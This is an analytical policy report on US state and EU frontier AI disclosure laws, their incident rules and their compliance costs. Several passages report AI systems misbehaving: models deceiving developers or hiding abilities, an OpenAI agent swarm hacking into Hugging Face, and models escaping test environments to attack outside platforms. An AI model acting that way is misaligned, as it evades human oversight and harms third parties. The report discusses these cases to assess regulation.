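No documented case of SB 53 delaying a model release has turned up. *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026), a CalMatters story republished by Lost Coast Outpost, reviewed the law's record in December, when California's legislators reopened the law. It covers complaints that the law is too weak and mentions no delayed release.

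No clear example of the law delaying a model release has become public. Trade groups opposed the law and would have good reason to publicize one, so a long delay is unlikely. A delay of a few days could still have gone unnoticed, because a lab might well keep quiet about it and outsiders would not know the reason for the release date.

The pace of AI progress overall is an even less precise measure of SB 53's effect. *Trust but Verify*, by a Carnegie Endowment team that includes Ziosi (2026), notes that AI made striking advances in mathematics and coding in the year after the law passed. These advances make it unlikely that SB 53 halted frontier research, but progress might have been slightly faster without the law.

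### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation of a breach came within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and said it was the first to reach the "high" cybersecurity risk level in its framework, which means it could help someone do serious harm through hacking. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had promised special safeguards for models at this level and released this one without them. The safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

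OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), and that this model lacked it. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model. It also conceded that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies and expert judgement.

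The Midas Project answered that OpenAI couldn't rule out such autonomy, since an earlier and weaker model had already led public rankings for completing tasks independently. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that sponsored SB 53, said the text didn't look ambiguous to him. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. The Lost Coast Outpost story ten months later mentions no fine or lawsuit under the law.

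Whoever is right, OpenAI released the model on its own schedule. If the Midas Project's reading is correct, OpenAI could have complied either by building the safeguards first, which might have taken weeks, or by rewriting one passage of the framework, which might have taken a day or two. Nolan quotes the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, as saying that SB 53 sets a very low floor, since a company adopts a plan of its choice, describes it honestly and changes it as needed. Such a law rarely gives a lab a reason to delay a release.

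### Incidents the law may have missed

Nobody outside the state government knows how many incident reports labs filed in 2026. The reports are confidential, and the first anonymized summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the state's listing, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

Companies may have filed very few incident reports under SB 53. In 2026, AI companies disclosed dozens of incidents in which they lost control of a model, including one in which a swarm of OpenAI agents hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. But Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) says it is unclear whether any incident of the past year met the threshold for a report, and that the public knows about these incidents largely because companies chose to disclose them.

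The uncertainty comes from the definition. An incident counts under SB 53 if it falls into one of these groups:

- Somebody gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
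- A model deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

If the Hugging Face attack injured nobody and did less than $1 billion of damage, only the last group could apply. OpenAI's lawyers would have to decide whether the agents deceived OpenAI and whether that increased catastrophic risk. The July 2025 draft would have been much more likely to cover this attack, because it included loss of control that damaged property, and any such deception of the developer even if catastrophic risk didn't increase.

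Narrowing the definition probably saved the labs only a little paperwork, since each report is just a few paragraphs long. But the state may have lost its right to be told about the kind of event the reports were meant to cover.

### Legal exposure, and the temptation to promise less

Critics argue that if a state can fine a company for breaking its own commitments, the company will make fewer of them. It may also run fewer tests, because it may have to publish the results and others may use them against it. SB 53 does create these incentives. The required test summaries cover only assessments that a developer carries out under its own framework, so a developer with a shorter framework has less to do, less to publish and fewer commitments it could break. The law excuses a false statement made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for a company that fails to follow its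 framework, which makes vague commitments safer for the company than precise ones.

In the Codex dispute, OpenAI settled an unclear commitment by choosing the narrower reading, which it put in the report it published with the model. This fits the critics' prediction, as does Zhu's finding that most changes weaken commitments. But the study includes versions from well before SB 53, and competition or experience could explain the weakening just as well. Showing that the law was responsible would require comparing revisions before and after 2026, or comparing companies the law covers with similar ones it doesn't.

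Supporters can reply that the legal exposure is small. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, private citizens can't sue for it, and a company can amend its framework whenever it likes, though the framework must still cover all ten required topics and the company must publicly explain any material change. A lab that tested less would also have to publish a thinner report than its rivals. This is only moderately reassuring, because many companies tolerated very low scores on the Transparency Index.

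The reply leaves out lawsuits under other laws, which SB 53 doesn't shield a developer from. A published test result might become evidence in a negligence case after an accident, and the damages could far exceed $1 million. But a court could probably obtain the company's internal test results anyway, so publishing them adds legal risk mainly by making them easier to find.

If this objection is correct, the result would be less safety rather than slower AI progress. A lab that promises less and tests less has fewer steps to complete before release, so it would move faster, at least until something went wrong. Legal exposure slows a lab only if lawyers hold up a release while they check it against the framework, or if the lab keeps a demanding promise that it would otherwise have broken. In the second case, SB 53 is partly responsible for the delay, but the lab chose the promise, and helping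 the public rely on such promises is a large part of the law's purpose.

### From disclosure to heavier rules

Critics' other main objection was that light-touch laws would turn into heavier ones, and such proposals soon followed in California. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026) reported that on 18 September 2026, two years after his veto, Newsom told state agencies to develop AI safety regulations. Two months later, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presented the resulting proposals. They included compulsory standards, independent testing both during training and before release, and powers to order an emergency shutdown and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input.

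Two bills followed on 7 December. AB 1, by Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, would rewrite SB 53. Developers would have to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before using it internally, not only before release, and the state would assign evaluators to work inside the large companies. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that the bill would let the Office of Emergency Services order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release. The bill would also cut the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 24 hours, and from 24 hours to one hour when lives are at imminent risk.

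AB 1 would also apply to more companies. It defines a large developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it also lowers the computing threshold tenfold, to 10^25 operations. The threshold for a catastrophic risk would fall from more than 50 deaths or serious injuries to one.

SB 27, by Senator Josh Becker, goes further. It would require developers to publish a monthly, independently verified report on how they divide their computing between risk reduction, research and serving customers. Charnock and colleagues thought labs should summarize this information or give it only to regulators, because it reveals research strategy. The same state office could then limit the computing labs use for frontier research and delay their use of new models to automate that research. Mowshowitz, who supports both bills,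 writes that SB 27 "can seriously slow down capabilities progress" and that this is its purpose.

Neither AB 1 nor SB 27 is law. The legislature can't move them forward until January 2027, and Newsweek notes that a draft federal bill would block state laws on AI development for three years. If either bill caused delays, attributing those delays to SB 53 would blame disclosure for the effects of powers that SB 53 doesn't contain.

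SB 53 might still be responsible for part of that cost if it made its successors more likely. Some of its supporters intended it to inform later rules. Ziosi and her co-authors describe it as a way to generate evidence for future policies and say it should not be the last word. They know the law's design well but are not neutral about it. Their lead writer, Scott Singer, helped write the California Report, and some of the team now work for Anthropic or for the state office that receives the incident reports. SB 53 also makes a stronger bill easier to draft, because it gave legislators a set of definitions and a responsible office to build on.

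However, the evidence that prompted the new bills mostly came from elsewhere. The Governor of California cites dozens of incidents in which models escaped from test environments and attacked outside platforms, along with labs' efforts to automate AI research. Bauer-Kahan complains that SB 53 may not have required anybody to report those incidents. Most of the pressure for new bills would probably have existed without SB 53. California's legislature had already passed prescriptive rules in 2024, before the state had any frontier disclosure law, but the governor did not sign them.

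If SB 53 makes a heavier law more likely, it is partly responsible for any delay that law causes. Suppose, for illustration, that a heavier law would delay frontier models by 30 days, and that SB 53 raised the chance of such a law passing from 50 to 55 percent. SB 53's expected contribution is then 5 percent of 30 days, or a day and a half. The change in probability could even be negative. In 2025 SB 53 gave legislators who were worried about AI a bill to pass, and gave Newsom one to sign a year after his veto. If that relieved some of the demand for stricter rules, SB 53 may have postponed them.

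## New York's RAISE Act: compliance hours and overlapping state laws

SB 53 has not visibly delayed a model, but it could still take up a lot of staff time. Very few people have tried to estimate how much, and the published figures are for a federal reporting rule that never took effect and an early draft of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Chatbots produced most of these figures. No lab appears to have published the hours it spent on SB 53 in 2026, which would be much better evidence.

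### The federal estimate of 5,000 hours

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, proposed that AI developers report to it every quarter. The proposal (Federal Register, 2024) covered anyone who trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, acquired a very large computing cluster, or planned to do either within six months. A company would notify the Bureau by email, and the Bureau would then send questions about the company's training plans, its security, who held the model's weights, and how the model had performed in safety tests. The company would have 30 days to answer, and seven days to answer any follow-up questions. The answers would stay confidential.

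The Bureau put the burden at 5,000 hours a year for all new respondents together, without explaining how it reached that figure. It thought that "between zero and 15 companies" exceeded the thresholds. Fifteen companies would average 333 hours each, or about two weeks of one person's time every quarter. That is the lowest average consistent with the Bureau's figures. If only five companies had to report, the average would be 1,000 hours.

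The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, objected that 333 hours "vastly underestimates" the work, citing industry experience but giving no number of its own (CCIA, 2024). It used the objection to argue for yearly or half-yearly reports and for 60 days to answer questions. Its members would have been well placed to know the burden, but they also had an interest in exaggerating it. The estimate was never tested, because President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025, before the rule took effect.

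### Chatbots as compliance officers

Rinehart (2025), of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, used another method in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* Rinehart asked three chatbots to act as compliance officers at a company covered by the federal rule and to estimate the hours needed in the first year and in each later year. For the first year, ChatGPT estimated 280 hours, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140.

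Rinehart concludes that official estimates are probably too low. The evidence for this rule is thin, since one chatbot's estimate was below the official average, one was slightly above it, and one was more than three times as high. The pattern was clearer for two Californian privacy rules he tested the same way, where Claude and Grok gave first-year figures well above the official ones for both rules, although ChatGPT did not.

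The official figures are unreliable and can be wrong in either direction. Rinehart cites a 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office, the federal audit agency, of 200 estimates of paperwork burdens. It found that agencies often relied on an analyst's personal judgement. One estimate was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours.

In June 2025, *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025) applied a similar method to New York's bill. Across several chatbots, the estimates for compliance ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each year after that. A full-time employee works roughly 2,000 hours a year, so the first year would require between half and one and a half employees.

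The chatbots had no records from a company that had complied with such a law, because none existed. Rinehart took the idea from a study in which language models simulated 1,052 real people based on interviews about their lives. The researchers then compared the simulations with the people. The compliance estimates lacked both the interviews and the comparison. Rinehart acknowledges this, and in March he called all the estimates "heroic". In June he took the wide spread of answers as a sign that the law would be unpredictable in practice, but it could equally mean that the chatbots were guessing.

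A Claude answer posted online, *New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis*, illustrates how such an estimate can arise. It estimates the hours needed for eight groups of duties. In the first year, the largest are writing the safety protocol, at 400 to 600 hours, and general legal work, at 400 to 500. The eight items add up to 1,900 to 2,600 hours, but the answer gives a total of 2,100 to 2,800. For later years, the items add up to 800 to 1,115 hours, but the stated total is 1,200 to 1,600. The 1,600 figure, which is also the top of Rinehart's range, is more than 40 percent higher than the 1,115 hours the items add up to.

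The estimates are also based on the draft that Rinehart read, which required regular outside audits and forbade the release of "unreasonably" risky models. The final Act does neither. Without the audits, the whistleblower programme and the pre-training duties, Claude's answer comes to 1,250 to 1,750 hours in the first year and 490 to 680 afterwards. That leaves out a few small duties that the final Act adds, but it also counts the work as if a lab were starting from nothing, when every large frontier developer should by now have a framework for California.

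### What 2,810 hours would cost

Even the highest of these estimates is small next to the companies' revenue. Rinehart quotes a wage of $100.61 an hour for lawyers, which California's economists used for the privacy rules. At that wage, 2,810 hours would cost about $283,000, or about 0.06 percent of the $500 million revenue threshold for a large frontier developer.

Both the wage and the hours could be too low, so it's worth checking how much this matters. Rinehart quotes the first three hourly rates below. The $1,000 rate is an assumption, and is roughly the hourly cost of a researcher who costs $2 million a year.

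| Who does the work | Hours | Hourly rate | Cost | Share of $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance officers | 2,810 | $42.67 | $120,000 | 0.02% |
| Lawyers | 2,810 | $100.61 | $283,000 | 0.06% |
| Contract engineers | 2,810 | $395 | $1.1 million | 0.2% |
| Lawyers, ten times the hours | 28,100 | $100.61 | $2.8 million | 0.6% |
| Top researchers, ten times the hours | 28,100 | $1,000 | $28.1 million | 5.6% |

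Only the cost in the last row would hurt the company, and reaching it would require 14 of its most expensive researchers to spend the whole year on paperwork. Even that would be only about 0.3 percent of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue. Rinehart also mentions an estimate, from the head of a cryptocurrency payments company, that the federal rule would cost $570,000 to $815,500 a year, which is at most 0.16 percent of $500 million.

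Rinehart's warnings that AI legislation could cost billions concern laws that cover far more firms than the RAISE Act does. California's officials assumed only 120 hours per company for the first year of its privacy risk assessments, but as many as 52,326 businesses might have to do one, and the official cost estimate was about $207 million. If eight frontier developers each spent 2,810 hours at the lawyers' wage, the industry would pay about $2.3 million in total.

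### Time taken from researchers

The RAISE Act's effect on the pace of AI progress depends more on whose time compliance takes than on what that time costs. A lawyer can spend a month on a framework without delaying a training run, but a lab may have only a few people who understand both the model and the risk tests, and it can't quickly hire more.

If a lab has 20 such people and a tenth of the 2,810 hours falls on them, each loses about 14 hours a year, or less than two working days. If all of it falls on them, each loses about 140 hours, or 7 percent of a working year. If the lab's progress depended entirely on those 20 people and slowed in proportion, a year's research would take about four weeks longer. This is close to a worst case for 2,810 hours, since lawyers and policy staff would do much of the work. But it shows that compliance could, under unlucky conditions, noticeably slow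 a lab's research even if the financial cost to the company were negligible.

Timing could matter too, because a transparency report is due by the day of release, when the people who ran the tests are likely to be busiest. An estimate in hours also leaves out waiting time. A report might need 40 hours of work and then wait a week for the general counsel to approve it.

The arithmetic also leaves out fees for auditors and state regulators, and the less direct harms from lost secrets, lawsuits and tests that a lab avoids running. Even a careful count of burden hours would not include these. In other ways, the estimates overstate the burden. They include work that labs would do without a law, and they assume that people write the documents, although labs could have their own models produce the first drafts.

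Burden hours are therefore good evidence that large developers can afford to disclose, but much weaker evidence about whether disclosure causes delays, because nobody has measured which lab staff spend those hours, or when.

### The Act that New York ended up with

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with legislators, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that the amendment adopted California's $500 million revenue test. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

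The required framework and transparency report are now the same as California's, according to Morrison Foerster. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* differs from California's SB 53 mainly in how developers deal with the state. A developer must report a safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred, while SB 53 allows 15 days. It also needs the state's agreement to send its summaries of internal risks on any schedule other than quarterly.

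New York also requires large developers to register. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current filing and payment of their share of the regulator's costs. This condition on doing business is, on paper, stricter than anything in SB 53, but the filing contains only names, addresses, major owners and three contacts, and a company renews it every two years unless something changes. The specific penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees, so a late form is unlikely to delay a model. Registration had opened by mid-November, when EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that the state's attorney general had set up a team to enforce the law.

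The compliance work that the regulator's future rules could add is harder to estimate. The new office, inside the Department of Financial Services, can add reporting and publication duties if it decides that they would help safety and transparency. It made its first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Governor Hochul said then that the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch". A prescriptive rule like that would probably take a new law, because the Act's power to add duties covers only reporting and publication.

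Much of Rinehart's criticism no longer applies to the Act. He asked why a developer that passed an independent audit should also have to prove that its model was reasonably safe, and the final version requires neither. A later AEI report, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), is more favorable to the three state laws and calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes too quickly for prescriptive rules.

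### Illinois and the first compulsory audits

Illinois passed the third law, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that the law is the first in the United States to require independent safety audits of frontier developers. Most of the law's reporting duties start in January 2027, and its framework and audit duties start a year later.

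The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor must have experience with frontier model safety, have no financial interest in the developer, and see the unredacted documents. The auditor's report must cover whether the developer substantially complied with the law's framework and disclosure duties, any material departures from them, and the company's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

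This audit checks compliance, and the Act doesn't require developers to wait for it before releasing a model. The Claude answer estimates that a similar audit would take 300 to 400 hours of staff time in the first year, which would cost at most about $40,000 at the lawyers' wage. The auditor's fee would probably be larger, but nobody knows how large. If it were $1 million, the fee and staff time together would cost a company at the revenue threshold about 0.2 percent of its revenue. The fee could be higher at first because few firms have the expertise, and the ban on financial interests will rule out some of them.

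The audits required by Illinois's law might raise developers' legal costs more than their staff costs. If an auditor finds that a developer broke its own framework, the auditor must describe the breach in a report that becomes public, apart from any redactions. The attorneys general of California and New York can read that report, and both can seek penalties when a developer breaks its framework. Illinois's law could therefore make it more expensive to violate the California and New York laws, without adding much to the cost of complying with them.

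### What a second and third law add

A developer that already complies with SB 53 has done most of the work for New York and Illinois.

| Duty | What New York adds to California | What Illinois adds to California |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Nothing substantial | Nothing substantial |
| Transparency report | Nothing substantial | Summaries that software can read |
| Incident reports | A 72-hour deadline and another recipient | A 72-hour deadline and two more recipients |
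| Summaries of internal risks | Another recipient | Another recipient |
| Registration | Every two years, with a fee | Every year, with a fee |
| Outside audit | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Whistleblowers | None | Similar protections under a separate law |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Law firms disagree about how to describe the result. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and says that together they amount to a national standard in practice. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) says that New York created "another unique state standard". Both are partly right, because the documents are nearly the same but each state has its own regulator, deadline and fee.

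For routine work, the documents matter more. A lab can write one framework and one system card, and send the same summary of internal risks to three offices. One incident report can also satisfy all three laws if the lab files it by the shortest deadline. Cutting that deadline from 15 days to 72 hours makes the short report more disruptive, since the people who know what happened may still be dealing with the incident. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, expects many labs to follow the strictest common standard everywhere, much as global companies did with Europe's data protection rules.

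Developers can't realistically avoid the duties by withdrawing from the three states, which legislators estimate make up roughly 40 percent of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). New York's Act also applies to models that operate in the state, so a developer can't avoid it by moving its offices elsewhere.

Having separate regulators matters more when something goes wrong. The duties in New York's and Illinois's laws apply in addition to any others, so complying with California's law is no defence. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about whether OpenAI had broken an ambiguous promise in its own framework. From 2028, three attorneys general could each answer that question differently. If all three won the maximum penalty, the total would be $3 million for a first violation and $7 million for a repeat. Large labs can afford these sums, but the prospect of three investigations could make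 their lawyers more cautious about what the labs promise in their frameworks.

The laws may also diverge. New York's regulator can add reporting duties. If California passes AB 1, it will have a 24-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and a lab that wants one procedure for the whole country will have to meet that deadline. More states may pass similar laws, since CSIS lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts with the same core elements.

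States could reduce the duplication by cooperating. Narayan (2026) points out in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that an existing platform for financial regulators could carry confidential safety reports between states. Developers would save time only if other states accepted the shared copy as a filing, which current laws don't provide for.

### The case for a single federal rule

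A single national rule would give developers one regulator, one deadline and one interpretation. It would also stop the strictest state from setting policy for the whole country, which matters to people who think voters in other states should have a say. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, argues that a patchwork of state laws threatens investment and burdens small businesses with "crushing compliance costs".

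This argument is stronger for AI law in general than for frontier disclosure. Dunne counts more than 1,200 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, almost 150 of which became law. A company that sells AI tools for hiring or lending may face many of these. But only three states have comprehensive frontier safety laws, and those laws are very similar and place their heaviest duties on companies that can easily afford them.

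Federal politicians have tried several times to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order that threatened to withhold federal funding from states whose AI laws conflicted with national policy. It also told agencies to challenge state laws that obstructed a "minimally burdensome national standard". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) identifies the New York and California laws as possible prime targets. According to Dunne, the order led several states to repeal or narrow AI laws, but it didn't stop these three.

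The most developed proposal is the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released as a draft on 4 June 2026. Obernolte's office said in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the two wanted comments before formally introducing it. Newsweek reported that they had still not introduced it by December.

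The draft would replace some state duties with lighter ones and others with heavier ones. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares it with the three state laws. Developers would have 15 days to report most incidents, as in California, and would not have to register their owners. Frontier developers with revenue of $50 million or less would be exempt. But large developers would need an audit every six months by a federally licensed firm, which would check both whether they had complied and whether their safeguards were adequate. Events that harmed nobody could count as incidents, so labs might have to report more of them. Fines could reach $1 million for each day a violation continued. A lab would file fewer copies of each document but undergo twice as many audits as Illinois requires, so its total workload might well increase.

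The draft would also leave some legal uncertainty. For three years it would block state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but not laws on what happens after deployment. SB 53 and its counterparts are the most likely to be blocked, but the Future of Privacy Forum warns that many AI laws don't clearly separate the two stages. Courts might take months or years to decide which duties survived, and labs would probably keep complying with any still in doubt in the meantime. After three years, states could regulate development again.

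All three state laws offer another way to avoid duplication by letting a developer follow a federal rule instead if the state judges it at least roughly equivalent, as Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* explains. In California and New York, this covers only incident reports. Illinois would also accept a federal substitute for its framework and audit duties if the federal rule required audits. These clauses would save labs some work without overriding any state law, but there is no federal rule for the states to accept yet.

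### Why not simply adopt SB 53?

Congress could also make SB 53 the national rule and bar states from going further, which would probably be the cheapest option for developers. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation opposes this in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*. It calls the law a good first step but says a federal version would need four things SB 53 lacks: checks on whether companies keep their promises, minimum standards for those promises, a way to update the rules, and emergency powers. Under SB 53, a company that finds a catastrophic risk in a model already in use has no specific duty to reduce it.

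The point about updating is the most persuasive because it applies even to people who like SB 53 as it is. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can fix an outdated definition. Congress can take years to amend a law even when most members agree. Within 12 months of taking effect, SB 53 already seemed to have missed the kind of incident it was meant to catch. If it had been a federal law that blocked state action, California could not now be considering AB 1. Americans for Responsible Innovation therefore wants a federal agency empowered to change which developers the law covers and what they must report. Developers might reasonably object that this would make their future costs harder to predict, as New York's rulemaking power already does.

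The group's other three demands would make the law more expensive, and minimum standards and emergency powers would make it more than a disclosure law. The group defends these demands mainly on safety grounds, without disputing that SB 53 is cheap.

Federal legislation could affect the pace of AI much more by blocking state laws than by reducing paperwork. Merging three sets of filings might save a lab a few hundred hours a year, while California's SB 27, which a federal law could block, would let the state limit the computing power that labs devote to frontier research. Newsweek reports that the federal draft could conflict with some of California's new proposals on testing and controlling AI development.

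## The European Union's duties for general-purpose AI models

American labs that sell in Europe must also comply with the European Union's AI Act, whatever Congress decides about state laws. The Act requires more than the laws of California, New York or Illinois. It covers many kinds of AI product and has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, roughly what American laws call foundation models. It applies to any company that offers such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (see the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

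All providers of general-purpose AI models have some basic duties, and providers of models with "systemic risk" have several more. These are the most capable models, which could cause large-scale harm. A model usually falls into this category if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Its provider must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of reaching that level or expecting to, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

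The upper tier has no revenue test, so a small company with a very capable model can face the full set of duties. This addresses the DeepSeek problem that Bommasani and colleagues raised about thresholds based on company size, but some of the companies paying for compliance may be much poorer than those covered by SB 53.

### Which duties are disclosure

The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out the basic duties, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* gives most of the extra ones for systemic risk.

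| Duty | Which models | Who sees the information | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | All, except open-source models without systemic risk | Regulators, on request | Disclosure |
| Information for companies building on the model | All, with the same exception | Those companies | Disclosure |
| Summary of training content | All | The public | Disclosure |
| Policy for complying with copyright law | All | No one, necessarily | Prescriptive |
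| Notification of a systemic-risk model | Systemic risk | The Commission | Disclosure |
| Model evaluation, including adversarial testing | Systemic risk | No one, necessarily | Prescriptive |
| Assessing and reducing systemic risks | Systemic risk | No one, necessarily | Prescriptive |
| Serious incident reports | Systemic risk | Regulators | Disclosure |
| Adequate cybersecurity | Systemic risk | No one, necessarily | Prescriptive |

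Five of the nine duties require disclosure, but only one of those five produces a public document. The technical documentation covers how the company trained and tested the model, and Prighter's *Annex XI* lists the model's architecture and number of parameters among the minimum contents. Google told the Transparency Index that rivals could use such facts to help reverse-engineer its approach. The AI Act requires regulators to keep these facts confidential, which removes most of the competitive harm from disclosing them, but companies still have to write them down.

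The public summary of training content is riskier for companies. The Commission published a template for it on 24 July 2025, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations*. Among other things, the template calls for large providers to list the top 10 percent of internet domains they scraped, measured by amount of content. A publisher that finds its site on the list has a lead for a copyright claim, which critics also fear will happen under California's AB 2013. Such lawsuits could cost a lab a lot of money, but they would slow its research only if it lost access to data it needed or had to retrain a model.

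### The Code of Practice

Articles 53 and 55 are short and leave a lot open, such as what counts as adequate testing. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025, fills in the details. Signing it is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show that it complies by some other adequate means.

The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that the transparency chapter comes with a standard form covering, for example, the model's data sources, energy use and computing power. A signatory fills it in before releasing a model in the EU, keeps it for at least ten years, and normally has 14 days to answer requests from companies that build on the model.

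Only providers in the upper tier need the safety and security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Before release, a signatory must:

1. identify the systemic risks that the model poses;
2. analyse each one, including by testing the model;
3. decide whether the risks are acceptable;
4. if they aren't, add safeguards and start again from the first step.

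Before release, it must also send a report on the results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It doesn't have to wait for the Office to approve the report.

The signatory may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. This prescriptive rule resembles SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky releases, which California left out of SB 53. The signatory chooses its own criteria, as in California, but must justify them and allow a safety margin for errors in its tests. If European rules delay a model, the most likely cause is this cycle of tests and safeguards, which can take weeks, rather than the report that describes it.

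The Code's fixed deadlines are less of a problem. A signatory must finalize its safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. A newcomer that realizes on 1 March that a training run will cross the threshold must notify the Commission by 15 March and finalize its framework by 12 April. Even if it uses all the time allowed, it can release the model on 26 April. Training a frontier model often takes longer than these eight weeks, and an established lab already has a framework.

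The Code also creates work before and after release. Signatories run lighter tests at chosen points throughout a model's life, including during training, and give outside evaluators free access, in some cases to versions with few safeguards. Each time they change their framework, they record how and why, much like the list of changes Zhu wants California to require. Samwald and colleagues acknowledge that assessing and reducing systemic risk deserves "significant investment of time and resources", though a signatory need not repeat earlier assessments that still apply.

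Incident reporting takes more work in the EU than in California. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists the EU deadlines. The first report is due within two to 15 days, depending on the incident's severity. Updates are due every four weeks until the company resolves the incident, and a final report is due within 60 days after that. An incident that takes ten weeks to resolve would require about four reports, while California might require one.

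More incidents may also qualify. The Act's definition of a serious incident, written for AI systems, includes a single death, serious harm to property, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. If the AI Office applies this definition to models, an attack like the one on Hugging Face could count even if it injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage.

A lab can reuse much of this work in America. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template from a group that tests frontier models, draws mainly on the European Code but also on SB 53. This overlap makes the evidence from California harder to interpret, because European duties began five months before SB 53 took effect. If a lab wrote a more thorough framework for the European Union in 2025, SB 53 would have seemed easy to comply with in 2026 partly because the lab had already done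 the work.

### When the duties began, and what the Digital Omnibus changed

The duties for general-purpose AI models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Models on the market before the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the legal text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

During the first year, the AI Office received information from providers and discussed their risk assessments with them. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these discussions "a first tool of choice" and says the Office will continue them. If the discussions fail, the Commission can now demand documents, test a model itself, require safeguards, restrict a model's availability on the European market, or withdraw it.

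The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026)). The percentage sets the maximum for companies with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could owe €300 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* adds that refusing a request for information is punishable on its own. These penalties give a cautious legal department a stronger reason to delay a release in Europe than in California.

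But the AI Office had only 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report recommending at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise models. Labs don't need the office's permission to release models, so the shortage mostly leads to fewer investigations rather than delayed releases.

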